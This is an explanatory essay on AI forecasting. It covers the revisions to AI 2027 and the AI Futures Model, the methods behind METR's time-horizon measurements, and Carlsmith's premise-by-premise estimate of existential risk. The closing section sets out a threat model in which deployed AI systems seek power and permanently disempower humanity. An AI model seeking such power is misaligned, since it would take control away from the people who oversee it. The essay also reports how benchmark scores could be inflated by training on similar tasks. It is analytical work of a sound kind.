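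Lifland conceded part of this. He had tried not to tune the inputs to fit his existing beliefs but thought he had probably done so to some extent, and he agreed that having so many adjustable inputs was a reason to distrust the forecast. He had hesitated to add a prominent warning because people outside his circle might then dismiss the forecast entirely, though he suspected that this reason was a rationalisation. The warning, added in December 2025, says that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

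In the authors' defence, AI 2027 offered only a "best guess" on its front page, informed by trends, war games and expert feedback. It compared the project to the US military's simulations of a war over Taiwan, which are useful even though nobody expects them to predict the war. The timelines supplement also listed FutureSearch's much later dates in the same table as the authors' own.

Their main argument is that people can't avoid making assumptions about timelines. Someone who goes to law school is betting that a legal career will still be worth having in ten years. People who won't estimate when human-level AI will arrive usually end up assuming it is far away. So the choice is between intuition alone and intuition combined with a model, and a model at least lets other people see which assumption they reject. Working on the forecast also seems to have changed the forecasters' minds. Lifland's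 median for broadly superhuman AI was in the mid-2030s a year before publication and around 2031 after he had worked on the forecast.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, sided mostly with the forecasters. He accepted many of titotal's specific points, including the need for more uncertainty throughout, but thought they changed the likely date and not the basic picture. He also thought that demanding the precision of physics would rule out any forecast involving human behaviour.

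Some of the disagreement is hard to pin down because titotal never said how likely he considered a superhuman coder by 2027 or 2030. An estimate of 20 percent for 2027 would be close to the corrected model's 30 percent, and the dispute would be mainly about presentation, whereas an estimate of 1 percent would mean a disagreement about AI itself. One commenter suggested, as a compromise, consulting many models, including some in which progress slows or stops, and giving this one little weight. Another wanted forecasters to report a range of medians whenever they had no real reason to prefer one value to another.

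The episode also started an argument about peer review. The economist Tyler Cowen took the critique as proof that warnings about AI need formal modelling and traditional review before anyone relies on them. Zvi called this absurd. He considers traditional peer review completely broken, and he thought the public exchange over the forecast was review working properly: "This is the peer! This is the review!" A commenter on his post objected that journals review papers before publication, and that most people who will ever read *AI 2027* read the uncorrected version. Public review also depends on somebody choosing to do it. titotal had planned to ignore the forecast and wait for it to fail, and opened the code only after a video about the forecast had drawn millions of views.

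## The AI Futures Model and its revisions in 2026

On 31 December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the AI 2027 simulation with the AI Futures Model. The new model covers both the arrival of superhuman coding and what follows, which the old code modeled separately. Visitors to its website can adjust the parameters and see how the predicted dates change. The site also keeps the authors' past forecasts at dated addresses, so readers can check what a forecaster expected before a given piece of news. On the front page of *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues now link to a forecast stored on 26 January 2026.

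### From effective compute to superintelligence

The model's central quantity is effective compute. If a company trains an AI with ten times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, effective compute grows 30-fold. The model assumes that AI's abilities rise with effective compute. It runs through three stages.

In the first stage, AI automates coding. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks, and the model combines the AI's work with that of human programmers. The stage ends with AC. In the December version, each author chose the 80 percent time horizon that AC would require, and the model used METR's trend to calculate the effective compute needed to reach it.

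The second stage automates what the authors call research taste, the judgement to pick promising experiments and learn from their results. It ends with SAR. In their August 2026 settings, they assume a top researcher's taste is worth about four times a median researcher's.

In the third stage, AI improves itself without human help until it reaches superintelligence. Coding labour and computing power determine how many experiments the company can run, and research taste determines how much it learns from each. The results make algorithms more efficient. This raises effective compute, which improves AI's coding and research taste. The loop is present but weak from the start, because today's AI already helps programmers. Whether it accelerates after SAR depends on whether AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

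### Repairs, and a later date

The AI 2027 program set the speed-up from AI research tools with a formula whose odd behaviour titotal exposed in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The new model instead calculates the speed-up at each date from the coding labour and research taste available then. The time horizon now depends on effective compute rather than the calendar date, so slower growth in computing power or research staff delays AC.

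The model still includes superexponential growth, but users can switch it off by setting one parameter to 1. A physicist who commented on the release argued for doing so. An engineer does perhaps ten years of actual software work in a career, the physicist reasoned, so an AI that reliably completes ten-year tasks is already superhuman and an infinite time horizon is unnecessary. The AI Futures Project still preferred the superexponential curve, but said that an exponential trend with a lower threshold was also reasonable and could be represented in the model. Another reader noticed that the documentation gave Lifland's threshold for AC as 125 years while the website showed 130, because the web app rounded the figure. According to METR's *february 2026 progress report* (2026), a METR researcher published a simplified version of the model.

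The AI Futures Project attributes a significant part of the three-to-five-year delay in full coding automation to lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. Small changes in these estimates have large effects because an early speed-up produces better AI sooner, which then speeds up research further.

The model's developers credit outsiders with finding particular faults in the old model, and they present the lower speed-ups as their own change of mind. The two overlap somewhat, since titotal had criticized the same early speed-ups. But correcting the formula had moved Lifland's median in the old model by only about nine months, so most of the delay must have had other causes.

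Newspapers made the change look larger than it was. According to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, the *Guardian*, the *Washington Post* and the *Independent* compared 2027, the authors' most likely year, with a new median. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the median can fall well after the most likely year. The website also opened with Lifland's parameters, which give later dates than Kokotajlo's. One reader took the headline to be a delay from 2027 to 2031 and said it had cost the team some trust. Kokotajlo told another reader on the AI Futures Project's blog that for him the shift was "more like from 2027 to 2029". The authors published a clarification and made Kokotajlo's parameters the website's default.

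### April 2026: faster doubling

The *Q1 2026 timelines update* moved Kokotajlo's median for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had estimated that the time horizon doubled every 5.5 months. After METR revised its measurements and newer models stayed on the fast trend, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5 months.

Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought AC would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate, and less if later doublings are faster. Lifland apparently kept his threshold, and his date moved at least as far, so the revised doubling time probably explains most of the change in both men's dates.

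A reader could follow nearly all of this, because METR publishes its time horizon results. The threshold was a judgement, but Kokotajlo gave the old value, the new value and his reason for the change.

### August 2026: coding uplift and revenue

The time-horizon threshold for AC had always been difficult to set. In December, Kokotajlo set it at three years and Lifland at about 125 years, a difference of more than five doublings. At a steady 5.5 months per doubling, that difference alone would put their forecasts two and a half years apart. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) doubted that any finite time horizon corresponds to AC, and added two other ways to locate AC.

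They prefer coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1. In the simplest version,

t = D × log₂((U − 1) ÷ (u − 1))

where u is the uplift today, U is the uplift at AC, D is the time that uplift minus 1 takes to double, and t is the wait. Kokotajlo's medians were 2 for u, 20 for U and 5 months for D. The extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings and about 21 months, so AC arrives in May 2028.

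Raising U from 20 to 32, the figure the full model implies, adds less than four months. The uncertainty is now in u, the present uplift. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value, based on a METR study that he and METR both thought underestimated the effect. Anthropic's employees had reported an average of 4 in an internal survey. If D stays at 5 months, a u of 1.04 gives a date in spring 2030, and a u of 4 gives September 2027.

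For revenue, they fitted a curve relating the leading company's annual revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks. Revenue had so far grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. They then guessed how much revenue a company would have when it reached AC. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to customers, and they could allow for these only by judgement.

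Each author gave the three methods weights and then adjusted the combined result. Their final forecasts for AC, assuming that companies go as fast as the technology allows, were:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

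Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. He had guessed the parameters without working out the results, so the agreement is some evidence, but he chose all the inputs himself, based on one view of AI progress. The authors acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously confirming their existing views. Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his own uplift parameters.

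Kokotajlo also used a cruder check, which compared actual progress with the scenario's pace. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of that pace. By July they had raised the estimate to 75 percent, which would put AC in mid-2027. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that the 65 percent mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction, and that uplift was only 17 percent of what the scenario had predicted. One of the scenario's authors answered that company revenue had since overtaken its prediction. The team now thinks AI was helping less in early 2025 than the scenario assumed, which explains part of the shortfall in uplift.

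In August the authors also corrected two faults, apparently without outside prompting. The model had assumed that the current pace of progress was what humans would have achieved unaided, which made its AC forecasts too early as AI began to help noticeably. The documentation had also implied that the forecasters allowed for government intervention and other deliberate slowdowns, but some of them had been explicitly assuming there would be none, which no one could have discovered by inspecting the code.

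Lifland still added time for unknown mistakes, but less than he had for the AI 2027 model, because the authors had tested the new model more thoroughly.

The August inputs were harder to check than April's because the uplift estimates relied partly on Anthropic employees' reports of their own productivity and partly on a private estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

### November 2026: filtering the simulated histories

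Less than three months later the authors revised their forecasts again, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about 1.9 times as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. They seem to have taken 80 percent of the extra 0.9, which is about 0.7, and added it to 1.

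Increasing the pace of progress 1.7-fold requires much more than a 1.7-fold increase in researchers' productivity. In one formula by Greenblatt, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × experimental computing power^0.45. If researchers become 1.7 times as productive and computing power stays the same, software progress rises only 1.34-fold. Overall progress rises by less, because it also depends on the computing power used for training.

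Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets, the model had put the probability of an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026 at less than 4 percent. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), reports that when the team reproduced the approximate trend of the *AI 2027* scenario, it reached 1.7 only around April 2027, five months later.

The new forecast comes from running many simulated histories with the model's equations and parameter distributions unchanged, then discarding those that did not match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. It consists of the dates at which SAR arrives in the remaining histories, and its median is February 2027. With Kokotajlo's inputs, more than 96% of the histories are discarded.

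The survivors are also unusual in that, in the median one, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. This had some independent support. Halstead had mentioned in August that, in preliminary tests by P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste on tasks with checkable answers.

Adding a second condition, that AI was speeding up progress 1.2-fold in May 2026, made the dates later. Most histories that reached 1.7 in November had evidently been below 1.2 in May and were accelerating even faster, so the second condition removed some of the fastest-accelerating ones.

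They compared the filtered model with several simpler extrapolations, most of which ignore any further speed-up from automation.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Filtered model, 1.7 in November | February 2027 |
| Research taste, extended at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
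| Tom Davidson's toy model of self-improvement | Some time in 2027 |
| Anthropic employees' reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

In August Kokotajlo had given SAR a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. Now all the authors thought it would probably arrive during 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which beats leading human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, would arrive before 2028. They published quickly because of the urgency and warned that the modelling might contain errors. They looked for the reason the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

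That makes the February date hard to rely on. Filtering can only select from histories the model can generate. If the model failed in November because an equation is wrong, the histories that pass the filter may be those in which extreme parameter values compensate for the error, and those values then affect everything later in those histories.

### A public model with a private input

Readers can confirm that the news was a surprise by looking up Kokotajlo's August forecast. In principle, they can also repeat the filtering to see whether 1.7 leads to February 2027. But outsiders lack the evidence to check the 1.7 itself, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

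METR published the curve of test scores from which it estimated the 1.9-fold acceleration, and within days the LessWrong user dprkay redrew it with other trend lines in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026). A one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, fitted the points quite well. Readers cannot rework the 80 percent figure in this way. METR called it a guess, and the public version contains only part of the evidence for it.

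In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) reasoned that a company whose researchers become more productive should buy them more computing power for experiments. Allowing for that extra computing power, he put AI's share of the acceleration below 50 percent. His argument relies on Anthropic's incentives because the amount of experimental computing power it added isn't public. The disagreement over AI's share considerably changes the number that goes into the filter.

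| Overall acceleration | Speed-up from AI if its share is 80% | Speed-up from AI if its share is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (METR's low figure) | 1.24 | 1.15 |
| 1.63 (dprkay's alternative) | 1.50 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 (METR's estimate) | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 3.0 (METR's high figure) | 2.60 | 2.00 |

Filtering on a single value also treats an uncertain estimate as a fact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 4 of every 100 simulated histories have a speed-up near 1.7 and 30 have one near 1.4, and that METR would be three times as likely to publish these findings if the true figure were 1.7. The odds of 1.7 against 1.4 are then 12 to 30, so 1.4 is still two and a half times as likely. A forecaster who took the model seriously in August should have raised the probability of 1.7 without treating it as certain. The authors' overall forecasts are more cautious than the filtered model, since they expect SAR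 at some point in 2027 and not specifically by February.

The simpler methods offer less independent support than their number suggests, because several also use Anthropic's data. The reported uplift looks especially doubtful. Tadepalli (2026) calculated in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that if AI really made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40 percent of their team's staff to keep the latest AI instead of a much older model. Tadepalli calculated that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3. The method based on employees' reports already gave the latest date in the comparison, and a lower starting uplift would make it later.

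In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the revision but put the probability of SAR in 2027 at slightly under 50 percent. He worried that some people were overreacting. He also thought that much of the change was overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid internal progress for months.

The forecast for TED-AI also depends on the assumption that an AI able to take over AI research will soon master all other cognitive work. Tadepalli points out that people with longer timelines usually dispute this assumption, because other fields may need data that is slow to collect. METR studied only AI research, so its findings would not settle that dispute even without Anthropic's redactions.

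## METR's time horizons: open analysis code, mostly private tasks

Both of the AI Futures Project's models use METR's time horizons, so errors in the measurements carry over into the forecast dates. METR publishes its analysis code and the results of the AI systems' attempts but keeps most of the test tasks private, so its model is partly published. Outsiders have redone nearly every step of the arithmetic but have found it much harder to check the tasks and the human completion times.

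### From timed tasks to a curve

The suite that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take people about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR pays skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can. It combines the times from successful attempts with a geometric mean, which gives very slow attempts less influence than an ordinary average would. Each AI attempts every task about six to eight times, and a program scores each attempt as a pass or a fail.

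For each AI, METR fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance that the AI passes a task that takes people time t. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80 percent horizon:

h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, which is close to METR's current fit for Claude Opus 4.6, the 80 percent horizon is about 71 minutes. With the same h and a β of 1, it would be three hours.

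The program finds the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Many tasks are variations on each other, so METR groups them into about 80 families and gives each task in a large family less weight. It computes error bars by repeating the fit on random resamples of families, tasks and attempts. METR then fits a line to the logarithms of the horizons against release dates to get the doubling time.

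A model's success rate on individual tasks near its 50 percent horizon can be far from 50 percent. GPT-5's horizon is 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always passes about a third, always fails another third, and has mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each task, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer.

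### What METR releases and withholds

METR's analysis code and a file of results are on GitHub. The file gives the outcomes of the AI attempts, a human time for each task, and whether that time was measured from people doing the task or estimated. It does not include the individual human times behind each average. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that 29 percent of the tasks had expert estimates instead of valid measurements.

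METR has published the instructions and solutions for only 34 of its 228 tasks, or 15 percent. They consist of one of the 66 shortest tasks, 28 of the 157 from a collection called HCAST, and all five from RE-Bench. METR probably withholds the others because AI companies could train on them. It asks companies not to train on the public tasks, and it tests open-source models only through hosting providers that agree not to store the private ones.

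*How to game the METR plot*, a post from December 2025, argues that keeping the tasks private gives limited protection against gaming. The best AI systems of that year had horizons between one and four hours, and the post counted just 14 tasks in that range. The HCAST paper describes the topic of every task, and most tasks of about this length are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises. A company could commission similar exercises and train on them, and passing one or two more tasks would raise the horizon noticeably. The post doesn't accuse anyone of doing this. Companies already had commercial reasons to train on this kind of work, so they could inflate the measure unintentionally.

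METR recalculated its time horizons without the public tasks to check whether those tasks were inflating the results. For most AI systems the 50 percent horizon changed by 5 to 10 percent, but for Claude Opus 4.6 it fell by 40 percent, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from removing the five RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of them, while Claude Opus 4.5 had never succeeded on it. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is just unusually good at optimisation problems like those in RE-Bench.

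### The penalty that flattened the curves

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how the program chose h and β. It should have looked only for the best fit to the results. Instead it had been maximising

C × (fit to the results) − β²

with C set to 10. Statisticians call the second term regularisation, and often use one like it to keep a parameter from taking an extreme value when data are scarce. Here it rewarded a small β, so all the curves came out slightly too flat.

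A flatter curve raises the 50 percent horizon of a strong AI. The suite has few tasks long enough that such an AI fails them, so the position of its curve depends mostly on tasks shorter than its 50 percent horizon, and flattening the curve around those tasks moves the 50 percent point further out. Suppose an AI passes two thirds of the tasks that take people 3.8 hours. With β at 0.6, its 50 percent horizon is 12 hours and its 80 percent horizon is 71 minutes. If a penalty lowers β to 0.52 and the curve still goes through the same point, the 50 percent horizon rises to 14.3 hours and the 80 percent horizon falls to one hour. A weak AI fails most of the tasks, so flattening its curve lowers the 50 percent horizon instead. METR reports this pattern in its own results, with 80 percent horizons generally too low for every AI.

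The correction lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent. Opus 4.6's horizon, the longest at the time, fell 17 percent, from about 14.5 hours to 11 hours 59 minutes. Both figures are very uncertain. Aigazine gives the 95 percent interval for the earlier figure as six to nearly 98 hours. Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, gives the interval for the later figure as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

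Some secondary accounts get the direction of the effect wrong. *Time Horizons Benchmark Numbers Are Understated by ~35%*, a post on the blog of the software company MindStudio, attributes the supposed understatement to regularisation and claims that giving every AI the same β would raise the published horizons by about 35 percent. When METR tried a common β, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to roughly 8 hours 20 minutes.

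In its explanation and update log, METR doesn't name the person who found the mistake, so it is unclear whether the open code helped. METR also doesn't say when the mistake began, but its phrase "original regularization" suggests that the penalty had been there since the first results in March 2025. Readers were running the public code by December 2025, so the mistake probably stayed in it for at least ten weeks and possibly for almost a year. As with the Chinchilla fit, the fault was in the quantity the program optimised, and the output looked plausible. METR corrected it by raising C from 10 to 100,000, which makes the β² penalty negligible.

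### How much the headline figure depends on the analysis

After correcting the mistake, METR tested how other reasonable choices would change its results. The table shows the effects of some of these choices on Opus 4.6, the model most sensitive to them because it was closest to the limit of the task suite. The last column shows how far each choice would move a forecast that starts from this model and assumes a steady doubling time of four months.

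| Calculation for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | Shift in forecast date |
|---|---|---|
| With the penalty | About 14.5 hours | 1.1 months earlier |
| Corrected fit | 12 hours | None |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a pass | 9 hours | 1.7 months later |
| Same β for every AI | About 8.3 hours | 2.1 months later |
| Adjusted for errors in human times | 7.6 hours | 2.6 months later |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours | 3 months later |
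| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in human times | 5.3 hours | 4.7 months later |

Counting every short task as a pass cuts the horizon by a quarter, even though it can only improve the AI's record. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures on them flatten the whole curve, much as the penalty did. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and its 50 percent point moves back towards task lengths the AI has attempted.

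Errors in the human times probably make the longest recorded times too long, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80 percent of its staff's estimates are within a factor of four. To correct for the exaggeration, it added increasing amounts of noise to the times, recorded how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The method is rough, and METR thinks the effect on the best models' horizons is about 30 percent but can't rule out anything from zero to 60 percent.

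METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these. Its error bars already allow for this uncertainty, often by a factor of two in each direction, and even the lowest figure in the table falls just inside Cotra's 95 percent interval. The intervals are so wide that those for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was obviously more capable.

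One of the alternatives METR tested came from Gus Hamilton, an outsider who had fitted a Weibull survival curve to METR's data. This kind of curve treats an AI's failure on a task like a death in a medical study. METR fitted one too and compared it with the other curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the missing results. The Weibull curve predicted them about as well as METR's own curve and gave Opus 4.6 a slightly lower horizon, about 11 hours. Giving every AI the same β produced the best predictions.

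Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, confirmed that a common β predicts better and then improved on that model. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the public results for 26 AI systems, and found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. They don't dispute the exponential trend, but their result implies that an AI whose horizon grows from three minutes to 30 has improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both increases are tenfold.

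### Does the trend survive other methods?

*How to game the METR plot* suggests that the logistic curve itself might have produced the exponential trend. In the comments, a METR employee replaced it with a deliberately crude curve and still got exponential growth. The employee attributed the trend to task lengths being spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale and AI systems' raw scores improving at a roughly steady rate. Another reader used a method that assumes no particular curve and found wider error bars but a similar trend. The post's author largely accepted this.

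The post also claimed that success was barely related to task length once the shortest tasks were left out. A reader had Claude rerun METR's public code without those tasks and found almost the same slope, with more noise. The open code let people settle these points in a comment thread, but they were working with old results, and two of them asked METR to update the public file.

Another commenter was uneasy about how METR converts scores into hours. OpenAI's o3 passed about 66 percent of the tasks, GPT-5 about 70 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 about 75 percent, yet Opus 4.5's time horizon is roughly twice GPT-5's and three times o3's. The commenter found it hard to believe that Opus 4.5 was that much better.

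One of the original paper's authors agreed that the small number of tasks was a serious limitation, and in January 2026 published a list of common misreadings. There, the author cites METR's interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Opus 4.5's horizon and admits to having no idea whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The author still stands by the long-run doubling time of six to seven months, because the measurements span several orders of magnitude and a twofold error in one model's horizon hardly changes the slope.

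titotal showed that very different growth curves fit METR's first 11 horizons. Moss later applied a Bayesian version of item response theory to the results on individual tasks in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026). This method, which comes from educational testing, estimates each AI's ability and each task's difficulty at the same time. Four growth curves fitted the data about equally well but gave very different dates for when AIs would have a 50 percent chance of success on long tasks.

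| Growth curve | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Superexponential (quadratic) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

The 125-year column matters because Lifland had chosen about that threshold for AC. The exponential and quadratic curves differ by more than two and a half years there, a far larger difference than any of the choices METR tested for Opus 4.6 made. A METR researcher objected that some of the curves would fit badly if the data also included results going back to GPT-2 in 2019. Those older results were in another folder, though Moss had thought they were missing from the public files. Adding them did not make any curve clearly the best fit.

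Moss also claimed that METR's 80 percent horizons were about ten times too long. Tasks that take people the same time vary greatly in how hard they are for AI, and Moss thought METR had calculated the horizon for a task of average difficulty. METR's researchers replied that their curve already reflects the mix of easy and hard tasks at each length, and Moss withdrew that description of their method. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and got 80 percent horizons about twice as long as METR's.

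The statistician thought the two models differed mainly because Moss had treated estimated human times like measured ones. A field in the results file shows which times are estimates, but the statistician admitted that its name was not especially clear. Moss had also wanted the individual human times, which would have shown how uncertain each average was. Moss warned that without them, all the ranges in the analysis were too narrow.

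### The human side of the comparison

METR also recorded how often people failed. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses those failures to define a different horizon, the longest task on which an AI is more reliable than METR's human testers. The testers' 50 percent horizon was 98 minutes, shorter than GPT-5's, but their success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer, so GPT-5's advantage ended at about 4.5 hours. By this measure, horizons had been doubling every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for METR's 50 percent horizon over the same period.

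The formula for the crossing point divides by the difference between the two slopes, so it is unstable when they are nearly equal. The human slope was −0.38 and Opus 4.5's was −0.40, which gave a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The author warned against taking that number seriously. If better-motivated people could pass half of the 16-hour tasks, instead of the 22 percent that METR's human curve implies, Opus 4.5's horizon would fall to 36 minutes.

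Nobody had collected better data on human reliability, so more openness would not have fixed this. METR gives little weight to its own data on human failures because people often failed for reasons unrelated to a task's difficulty. It also excludes failed attempts when calculating how long a task takes, which probably makes tasks look shorter than they are.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (November 2026), the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results, using code written almost entirely by AI. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version.

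ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If METR did, the long tasks would look shorter than they should relative to the short ones, and the doubling time itself could be wrong. ErnestScribbler asked for the data needed to check this, which METR has not released.

According to the statistician who replied to Moss, people had completed only about five of METR's 30 longest tasks under timed conditions. The completion times for the rest are estimates. Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, has pointed out that if those estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

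### Running out of long tasks

Most of the tasks behind METR's original results took people eight hours or less. In early 2026 METR moved to a new suite, Time Horizon 1.1, which added longer tasks, removed flawed ones, and increased the total from about 170 to 228. Estimates of the recent rate of progress also rose. *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with a pre-2024 rate of threefold a year.

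The new suite was nearly exhausted within weeks. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of its 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. In January, her median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. By March, she expected more than 100 hours and doubted that METR could build tasks to measure it. She also questioned whether very long tasks are the right test, because most software projects that take a person months are collections of shorter jobs. AI systems that can reliably do 80 hours of work might therefore manage much larger projects by dividing them up.

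On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. None of the suite's tasks is longer than 30 hours, so a strong model's results provide little information about where it begins to fail, and a better curve can't supply what is missing. The limit also affects forecasts, because every threshold the AI Futures Project has used for AC is far above 16 hours.

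METR published its next round of measurements on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but AI systems do worse when a task calls for judgement. In one test, the systems designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. An outsider could not check a score like that from a results file alone, and would also need to read and judge the evaluations.

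## Carlsmith's estimate of existential risk and estimates given without a model

Timeline modellers can start from prices, test scores or revenue. Nobody has comparable data on how often advanced AI causes disaster, so a risk estimate must rest mostly on judgement. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) split his estimate into six parts and published each one. He considered one kind of disaster, in which AI systems with the wrong objectives seek power over people and permanently keep it.

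Each of his six premises is about what happens by 2070, and each probability assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers can affordably build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what power would allow it to do | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
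| 3. Building a version that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building one that will but still looks attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

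Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 percent and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for disasters that don't quite fit the premises.

Carlsmith's estimate is a published model, although it has no code or dataset. It multiplies probabilities stated in the text, so anyone can redo the calculation. A reader who is certain that the AI in premise 1 will be feasible by 2070 can change that premise's probability from 65 to 100 percent and get an overall risk of 7.9 percent. The inputs are harder to check. Carlsmith gives a paragraph or more of reasons for most of them, but the 65 percent comes from a personal forecast of AI progress that he doesn't explain in the report.

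The wording of Carlsmith's premises is also public, which has helped readers settle what he claimed. When one critic complained that the estimate gave only an 80 percent chance that anyone would even try to build agentic AI, another reader replied by quoting the premise, which concerns strong incentives to build systems with all three of the listed properties. Other researchers have reused the structure. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), for example, includes a table that matches its claims to Carlsmith's premises.

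In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen to above 10 percent, but he gave no reason and no new values for the premises. A change of mind about timelines can't explain the rise alone. With the old values for the other premises, even certainty about premise 1, plus two points for other scenarios, gives just under 10 percent. Doubling either of the 40 percent figures would be enough. A year later, in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith 2023), he wrote that he had come to put less weight on his relatively sceptical gut feeling about the danger, which may be part of the reason. The note also gives only a lower bound. Someone who had seen others in the field do the same complained that readers remember the lowest number in the range and never learn the actual estimate.

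### The reviewers' own numbers

Open Philanthropy asked others to review the draft and fill in their own probabilities. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) linked to the reviews and summarised them in a table, which eventually covered twelve reviewers. An academic economist also wrote a review but declined to publish it in that format. Open Philanthropy later recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment for a further review by superforecasters, 21 of whom took part.

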